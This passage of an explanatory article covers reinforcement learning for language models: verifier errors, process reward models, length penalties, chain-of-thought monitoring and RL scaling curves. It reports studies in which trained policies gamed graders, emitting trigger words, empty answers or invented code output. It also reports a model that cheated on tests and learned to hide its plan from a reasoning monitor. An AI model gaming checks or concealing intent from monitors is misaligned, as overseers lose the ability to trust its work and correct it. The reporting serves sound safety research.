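The model's reasoning also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, though nothing rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning by itself to think for longer and revise its work. That is probably broadly right, but a higher length limit also contributed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. An attempt that hits the limit never reaches a final answer, so the old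 limit had presumably cut off some attempts that might have succeeded.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training text being mostly English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, the language-consistency reward that DeepSeek added later kept answers consistent, while training without it led to more and more mixing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also much weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on general requests. Its win rate was 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model compares answers to such requests. DeepSeek-R1, which also trained on written examples and preference rewards, reached 87.6%.

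### From answers to actions

Developers can use the same kind of reward for agents, which act through tools over many steps. The training data in *DeepSeek-R1* already included 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub. The policy received the faulty code and a description of the fault, and had to produce a version that passed all the unit tests. But evaluation took so long that DeepSeek did little training on software engineering, and the model improved little on its predecessor in that area.

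*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an account by outside analysts, describes how other companies went further. OpenAI trained o3 in environments where it could call several tools in one attempt. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in more than 20 domains, using rules to grade some tasks and model judges, with or without a reference answer, to grade others. OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on a mix of tasks with known answers and tasks that a model graded by a rubric.

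Computer tasks are harder to run than mathematics problems. Patel and AJ note that these tasks often last several hours, and that websites interrupt agents with captchas and other bot defences. If the connection drops halfway, the end state is wrong and the agent may get a reward of 0 for work it was doing well.

By September 2026, researchers had audited the graders in several agent environments. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how errors in those graders affect training, so the controlled evidence comes from mathematics and short programs.

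### What a pass means

"Verifiable" means that a rule can check the answer, but the rule can be wrong. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative).

| Check | How a good answer can fail | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Match the final answer | It has an unexpected form | Faulty reasoning arrives at the right number |
| Run unit tests | The tests need a detail that the task never mentioned | The tests miss the inputs that break the code |
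| Check a formal proof | The formal statement is unprovable, though the original claim is true | The formal statement is weaker than the original claim |
| Inspect the end state | The agent reached the goal in a form the script does not recognise | The agent also damaged something the script ignores |

Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares strings, for example, will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In the mathematics results that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on a checker's settings. When Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of common checkers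 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because a handful of inputs can't cover everything a program might do. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. But tests can also reject correct programs, especially if a model writes the tests. In an audit by Rajan (2026), 61.9% of the model-written tests meant to repair weak test suites wrongly rejected the reference solution.

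Lean's kernel is about as strict as a checker can be, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement. If someone translates a hard theorem into Lean with a condition that no number satisfies, the statement is trivially true and a one-line proof may pass. An audit of five Lean benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's review produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements like this one and unprovable statements.

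### A verifier with a 5% error rate

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability p, then

share of rewarded answers that are correct = p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

If the policy gets 1% of 1,000 attempts right, the verifier accepts all 10 correct answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the rewarded answers are correct. If the policy gets 30% right, the verifier accepts 300 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, and about 90% of the rewarded answers are correct. The verifier's acceptances are therefore much less reliable on hard problems or early in training.

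Despite the 17%, training still favours correct answers if the errors fall on wrong answers at random. The average reward in the first case is about 0.06, so a correct answer has a plain advantage of 0.94. A wrong answer has an advantage of 0.94 one time in 20 and −0.06 the other 19 times, which averages about −0.01.

Now suppose the verifier always makes its mistake on the same kind of wrong answer, such as one that contains a certain phrase. Every such answer gets 0.94, the same as a correct one, and the policy produces about five times as many of them, so it will probably learn to use the phrase.

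### How much error training tolerates

For random errors, Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure of what is left of the signal:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Here the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. In the example above, J is 0.95. With plain advantages, random errors multiply the average signal by J, so learning should slow down as J falls and stop when J reaches zero. When J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

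Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. The model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They inverted the test results of every rollout in a random share of groups. Clean training raised the average score on separate problems from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score was within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. These figures are uncertain because the team tested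 on only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from clean training runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The same error rate did more damage when it applied to individual rollouts than to whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with clean training, 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted, and 0.864 with 10% of individual rollouts inverted. The way GRPO normalises rewards within a group may be one reason. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, inverting all of them still leaves them with equal rewards, so the group provides no learning signal. Inverting each rollout with a 10% chance creates at least one false success 57% of the time, and a lone false success gets a normalised advantage of about 2.6.

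Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each experiment only once, and the two verifiers differ in the number and pattern of their errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of verifier errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer can always be computed, and building specific mistakes into the verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid that format. When the verifier rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

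Systematic false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then got the same reward, so the policy stopped improving. When the verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with that word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write code it could not run and then invent the output.

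The initial error rate did not predict these results. Training could collapse when near misses were accepted on only one side of the right answer, but it only stalled when they were accepted on both sides, even though this produced more errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger brought. A word that earned the false reward only half the time did not cause this damage.

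A policy trained with flawed tests does not always learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured where false positives occur in existing test suites and tracked their effect during training. The false positives raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and they did not become more common over 800 steps.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy. Shao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Other models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but the Qwen model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for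 Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad rewards on older mathematics benchmarks may therefore come from what the model already knew.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Outside such experiments, developers rarely know their verifier's error rate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to write good tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects. A model is given the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes after its change. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

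In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one problem requires a change in how a tool reads type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

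The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Selecting problems this way favours tests that reject correct solutions and would tend to miss tests that accept wrong ones. Rajan's automated search, in Gupta and Joshi's review, looked for such tests and found that a known wrong fix passed on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled.

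The audit also concerns a benchmark, which measures a model without changing it. If a developer trained on such problems, a policy that fixed the fault but chose a different function name than the tests required would get 0, and one that remembered the name from pre-training would get 1. OpenAI saw signs of such memory when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced a parameter the tests required. DeepSeek's bug-fixing problems also came from GitHub issues with unit tests, so they may share these flaws, but the audit doesn't show how often.

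### Where rules run out

Checking takes the least computation for numerical answers, multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles and short programs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) treats the computation for rule-based rewards as negligible, whereas a learned model that scores reasoning steps takes a noticeable share of the compute budget. A check that needs little computation can still take a long time, as DeepSeek found with software tasks. Formal proofs are quick to check but hard to write, and no rule can decide whether an essay or a business strategy is good.

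When answers are hard to check, designers often change the question. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them, and used 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to check, but a policy that guesses at random among four options gets the reward a quarter of the time.

Another approach is to have a model judge whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer. This recognises more correct answers, but the policy can learn to fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon. When they trained a policy against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

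Developers can limit that risk by using the model only to recheck answers that the rule rejects. TinyV, a method in Gupta and Joshi's review, does this with a small model, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each step take 6% longer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use a similar recheck to estimate the rule's false-negative rate during training, and then correct the updates for it. Neither method catches wrong answers that the rule accepts.

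Verifier errors that reward wrong answers are hard to find. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect them, even when reward is rising and correctness is falling. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled solutions per problem predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false rewards.

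For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

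## Rewarding outcomes, steps or reasoning

A preference score or test result usually arrives once, at the end of a rollout that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of the rollout deserve the credit or blame.

Suppose a policy writes a 20-step solution and makes its only mistake in step 7. Basic GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, so training makes the six good steps before the mistake less likely, as well as the mistake itself. Over many rollouts this error tends to correct itself, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but the correction is slow. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 rollouts with the step and 800 without it before the difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

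An outcome reward depends only on how the rollout ends, while a process reward scores the steps along the way. Outcome rewards are slow and can favour bad habits. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a derivation, which encourages policies to guess and fabricate their reasoning.

### When a bonus for progress is safe

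Designers of game-playing and robotic agents have long added small bonuses for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. In one of their examples, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

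A task with three places shows how this happens. An agent can move from the start to a checkpoint, and from the checkpoint either to the finish or back to the start. Reaching the finish gives a reward of 4 and ends the task. A discount factor γ multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every move before the one that earns it. Going straight to the finish takes two moves, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

If the agent also gets a bonus of 1 each time it reaches the checkpoint, the direct route is worth 1 + 3.6, or 4.6. Shuttling between the start and the checkpoint forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, which equals 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy now never finishes.

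The theorem replaces the bonus with a difference. The designer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 1 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere, the two kinds of bonus compare as follows.

| Move | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start to checkpoint | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
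| Checkpoint to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Checkpoint to finish | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

One trip round the loop now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1), which is zero. The direct route earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1), or 3.6, the same as without any bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The first bonus contains +γΦ for the second state, and the next bonus, discounted by γ, contains −γΦ for the same state. Every state in the middle drops out this way. If the potential is 0 at the end, only −Φ(first state) remains, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this when the designer knows nothing about the environment's rules and rewards. The theorem covers only which policies are best, so a badly chosen Φ can still slow learning.

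For a language model, the state is the text so far, and a natural potential is the probability that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. Suppose this probability is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.6 after the first step, falls to 0.1 after the second, and the attempt then fails. Without discounting, the bonuses are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1. They add up to −0.3, as they would for any rollout on this prompt, but the individual bonuses show that the second step made success much less likely. They help only when the trainer credits each step separately. If it pooled them into one total per rollout, GRPO would cancel them by subtracting the group average.

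Most process rewards do not have this form. They give a positive score to each step that looks good and do not subtract it later, so the theorem does not apply to them. If every sound step earns 0.9 and the trainer adds up the scores, a 10-step solution earns 9, and the same solution split into 20 smaller steps earns 18.

### Models that score steps

Developers train process reward models to score the steps of a mathematical argument automatically. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for these models. OpenAI's labelers marked individual steps in model-written solutions to competition problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities. A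 solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, and lowering one of those steps to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25.

The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and tested different methods for choosing one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. This was a strong result for picking among finished solutions, but the policy that wrote them was not trained against the scores, so it had no opportunity to learn which incorrect solutions would score well.

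An earlier DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome and process feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school word problems. Process feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, mainly helped the models reason correctly.

Later models differ in what a step score means. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests two families that it describes as the frontier of open process reward models for mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so the score after the last step serves as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the lowest step score serves as the reward. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the reward is 0.9 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

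There is little recent evidence that process rewards train better policies once the compute used by the extra model is counted. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with roughly equal compute budgets, using rewards that ranged from a plain check of the answer to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The best runs reached 70.8% with the plain check and 71.4% with the process reward model, a difference of three of the 500 test problems, which is well within chance. A shared judge also rated the quality of the reasoning. The policy trained with the process reward model scored 0.761 at its best, slightly below the 0.780 of a policy trained with rule-based partial credit. The experiments cover one model family with few repetitions, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

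A policy trained against a process reward model can also learn to exploit it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a model trained on human step labels with one trained without them, and policies exploited both. With the supervised model as grader, the policy learned to produce empty or nonsensical responses that still received high rewards. This did not happen with the unsupervised model. To find out why, the researchers trained another model with the ordinary supervised method on Lightman's dataset, but replaced the human labels with labels from the unsupervised model. The empty responses disappeared, which suggests that the human labels had caused them, rather than the training method. The policy then exploited the new model by putting its whole solution into one long step.

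That exploit is nearly the reverse of cutting a solution into 20 pieces. It plausibly works because a single step gives the grader only one place to record an error. DeepSeek had already said that it abandoned process reward models partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is correct.

Researchers are now looking for such weaknesses before training begins. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for altered solutions whose correctness has verifiably changed and checks whether the reward model's total score goes up. The method collects different kinds of failure, because one successful attack reveals little about how many others exist. *Reward Under Attack* sets several requirements, including that rewording a solution should not change its score and that training on the score should improve real accuracy,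 which it did not do for the policies that submitted empty responses.

### Charging for length

Long reasoning often improves accuracy, but every token costs computation and makes the user wait. The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed price per token:

reward = 1 if correct, 0 if not − price × thousands of tokens

Suppose that on a hard problem the policy can write 2,000 tokens and succeed 70% of the time, or write 8,000 and succeed 85% of the time. The extra 6,000 tokens raise expected reward by 0.15, so training favours the longer attempt only if the length penalty is below 0.025 per thousand tokens. On an easy problem where the same two lengths succeed 98% and 99% of the time, the threshold is only about 0.0017. A penalty of 0.01 would therefore shorten the reasoning on the easy problem and leave it long on the hard one, which is roughly what a developer wants.

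GRPO complicates the use of a length penalty. If all the rollouts in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, so a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal now trains the policy to be brief. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the effect of the penalty's size. Two correct rollouts with rewards of 0.98 and 0.92 get the same normalised advantages as two with 0.8 and 0.2. A developer who sets a small penalty and expects gentle pressure may therefore get strong pressure on the problems the policy has mastered.

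Developers have tried several ways to limit the loss of accuracy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) compares each rollout's length with the shortest and longest in its group, gives short correct answers a bonus, and never gives a wrong answer a bonus for being short. Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow early training, so it phased the penalty in. *DAPO* applies no penalty to the first 16,384 tokens, then raises it steadily until it reaches 1 at 20,480. This mainly discourages rollouts that reach the length limit and does little to shorten ordinary ones.

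A length penalty depends only on how long the reasoning is, but it discourages every sentence that does not help the answer. These may include sentences in which the model mentions that it is guessing or taking a shortcut.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, to find out how the model decided what to do. Penalising any bad intentions that appear there would seem a natural next step.

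Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. While training on programming tasks, a reasoning model had learned to pass the tests without doing the work. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. The team resumed training from a version that predated widespread cheating and added a penalty whenever the second model found an intention to cheat in the reasoning.

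A little of this training helped. The policy cheated less openly and solved somewhat more tasks properly. With more training, it still cheated at a high rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan, and the monitor that had supplied the penalty could no longer detect the cheating.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, a flagged plan loses 1, and the policy can solve a task honestly 20% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.2 on average, open cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Open and silent cheating can involve the same actions and differ only in wording, so a policy that has found one is close to the other. More generally, if a grader rewards reasoning for looking harmless, training favours anything that makes it look harmless, whether or not the behaviour is honest.

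OpenAI has since tried to keep models' reasoning from affecting their reward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), one of OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

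OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which leaves it out, and that the company measures this monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the models' limited control over their reasoning text as reassuring because it makes them easier to monitor.

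### Accidental breaches

Developers who decide to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning can still expose it by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described several such failures at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The report draws partly on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. When training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such exposure.

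Redwood Research argues that inspecting the exact grader input for 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood also suggests an automatic test in which the developer alters only the reasoning in a rollout and checks whether the reward changes.

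In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect such exposure, scanned its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also been given the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect of the reasoning on the grader's scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability.

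The reviewer mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm is unlikely, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. He still worries about effects too rare for these tests to detect. For example, the policy might mention a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader might lower the score only in those. That would be about 15 rollouts per million overall (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). The average scores would hardly change, but training might still teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal. He thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened.

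OpenAI ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one applied that pressure to more samples than any of the affected released models had received. Redwood finds these results convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad intent might disappear faster or slower, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them directly.

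### More signal or an honest record

Rewarding the reasoning has advantages. Even when every attempt at a problem fails, a nearly correct attempt can earn higher step scores than a hopeless one. Rewards can also make reasoning easier to follow, as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward did. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues presented step-by-step supervision as the safer method, since it rewards a process that people have approved instead of any route to the right answer.

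The experiment by Baker and colleagues weakens that argument, because people and graders can approve only what the policy writes, and a policy can write acceptable steps while acting on something else. The risk depends on what the text is for. The steps of a mathematical proof are part of the product, and a careful checker can find a gap in them even if the policy hides it. Notes about what the policy intends to do help a monitor mainly because training has not rewarded the policy for making them sound good. A developer can therefore grade the steps of a finished proof and leave the working before it ungraded, though this gives up some of the extra signal.

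Redwood Research notes that training on outputs alone can still change the reasoning, and that later models can pick up uninformative reasoning from earlier models' outputs in their training data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, and that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. He thinks the main cause is that the models do not distinguish sharply between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, where graders are supposed to look. Redwood's review therefore warns developers and activists against concentrating too much on whether graders can see the reasoning.

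## How measured reward grows with training compute

In pre-training, small runs give a good idea of how a larger, more expensive run will perform. As compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) grows, the model's prediction error on new text falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe describes how developers use such laws to estimate a large model's performance before they train it. Wolfe finds scaling laws for reinforcement learning much messier and more dependent on the particular experiment.

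A scaling curve for reinforcement learning relates compute to measured reward. Researchers fit the curve to the early part of a run and use it to predict the average reward later.

### A curve with a ceiling

A success rate can't rise above 1, so any curve that predicts one has to flatten eventually. Khatri and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use a sigmoid. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

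reward at compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (midpoint / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that measured reward should approach as compute grows without limit. The midpoint is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Suppose a policy starts at 0.20, its ceiling is 0.61 and its midpoint is 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). The most it can gain is 0.41.

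| GPU-hours | Reward if B = 1 | Reward if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.282 | 0.224 |
| 2,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 8,000 | 0.528 | 0.586 |
| 32,000 | 0.586 | 0.608 |

When B is 1, increasing training from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours raises measured reward by 0.123. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 adds only 0.058 and takes four times as many extra hours, so each extra hour adds less than an eighth as much. With a higher B, the policy gets close to its ceiling sooner, but its reward is lower before the midpoint.

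To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection and had the policy attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, from the fit because reward rises almost in a straight line during that period and follows the curve only afterward.

The researchers' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted that the policy would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers dropped the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The two formulas are nearly identical far beyond the sigmoid's midpoint, so a power law fitted only to late data also gives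 the right ceiling, but that data isn't available until much of the run is complete.

### What raised the ceiling

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first tried changes to a GRPO-like method one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then did runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, each with one part of ScaleRL switched back to the original.

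In the first round, one of the biggest improvements came from higher numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the policy run different low-level code, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, and small errors in that ratio can disturb training. When both programs computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

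Training with the CISPO loss also reached a much higher ceiling than training with DAPO's loss. CISPO only caps a token's weight where the clip in GRPO and DAPO would drop the token from the update. Larger batches and a longer limit on rollouts also raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller model used.

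Other choices mainly changed how fast the policy approached its ceiling. For example, letting the generators keep producing text while the trainer updated the policy cut idle time and raised B, but moved the ceiling very little. How the loss was averaged over tokens and how advantages were normalised also mainly affected speed.

In the second round of runs, most versions of ScaleRL with one part switched back reached about the same ceiling as the full recipe, including the versions with DAPO's loss and with lower precision. Three identical runs had produced ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The versions differed mostly in speed, with a B of 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore shows the effect of higher precision on a fragile recipe, and the other parts of ScaleRL apparently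 prevent much of the damage that lower precision causes. Removing the precision fix still hurt results on Scout. Because a ceiling depends on the whole recipe and the model, it is risky to credit any one ingredient with a fixed number of points.

Comparing methods on a small compute budget can favor the one with the lower ceiling. For example, a second method with a ceiling of 0.52, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, B = 1 and the same start of 0.20 would be ahead of the method in the table until about 2,600 GPU-hours. By 16,000 GPU-hours, it would have reached 0.50, while the method in the table would have reached 0.56. A team that chose between them at 2,000 GPU-hours would therefore pick the method with the lower reward at 16,000. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, where small batches looked better early and then fell behind.

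Fitting both curves and comparing their ceilings avoids the mistake only if both runs stay stable. The original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were reaching the length limit. The early points on a smooth curve don't predict such a breakdown.

### What stays fixed

The formula applies only while the model, training data and grader stay the same. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the same kind of automatic checker marked them. So the ceiling of 0.61 is the level that one recipe approaches with one model on one kind of problem. In the study, changing the model or allowing longer rollouts produced a new curve with a new ceiling.

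The curve also predicts only what the grader measures, so a policy's score can rise exactly as predicted while the quality of its work declines. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on the AIME competition rose along with the success rate on held-out problems, but they leave open how well such gains carry over to other tests. When they trained one policy on mathematics and code together, performance in each subject followed its own smooth curve.

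### Prompts, attempts and updates

Two runs with the same budget can spend it very differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure a budget by the number of rollouts:

total rollouts = prompts per batch × attempts per prompt × updates

A budget of 512,000 rollouts allows 1,000 updates if each uses 32 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, but only 125 updates if each prompt gets 128 attempts.

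The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 8 to 2,048 attempts per prompt. When compute was limited, few attempts and many updates worked best. With more compute, runs with few attempts levelled off and runs with more attempts overtook them. On easy problems, which the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts rose to about 512, and increasing it to 2,048 brought no further benefit.

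Small groups have an early advantage partly because the same number of rollouts yields more mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures and so give the model a chance to learn. For a task with a 1% success rate, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, compared with 72% of groups of 128, but the larger groups need eight times as many rollouts. A thousand rollouts therefore yield about 9.3 mixed groups of 16 and only 5.7 mixed groups of 128, though each small group gives a noisier estimate of what worked.

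Cheng and colleagues attribute the later advantage of large groups partly to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a success rate near zero, but there were fewer of them with larger groups.

On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem levelled off earlier. Very large groups of attempts used too much of the compute budget on problems that stayed unsolved. The best number also depended on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 problems, the policy benefited from up to 512 attempts, but with 500 problems it did best with 256 and began to overfit at 512.

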